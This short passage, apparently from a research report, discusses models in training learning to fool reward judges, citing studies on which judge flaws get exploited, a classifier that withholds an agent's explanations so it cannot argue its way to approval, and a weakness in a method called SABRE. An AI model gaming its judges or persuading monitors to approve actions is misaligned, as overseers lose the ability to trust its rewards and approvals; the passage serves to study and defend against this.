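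Better judges reduce the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that models in training fooled more accurate judges less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and model. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which of a judge's known flaws a model learns to exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval for an action. Lee and colleagues recommend monitoring training with two other judges, having people check a sample of replies, and repeating the checks whenever the judge changes.

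SABRE is less exposed to this problem because its labels come directly from the oracle and it gets no reward for a "safe" answer. But its last step maximises reward over everything the remaining rules allow, so if the safety class is wrong and those rules allow a dangerous, high-reward action, that step will favour it.
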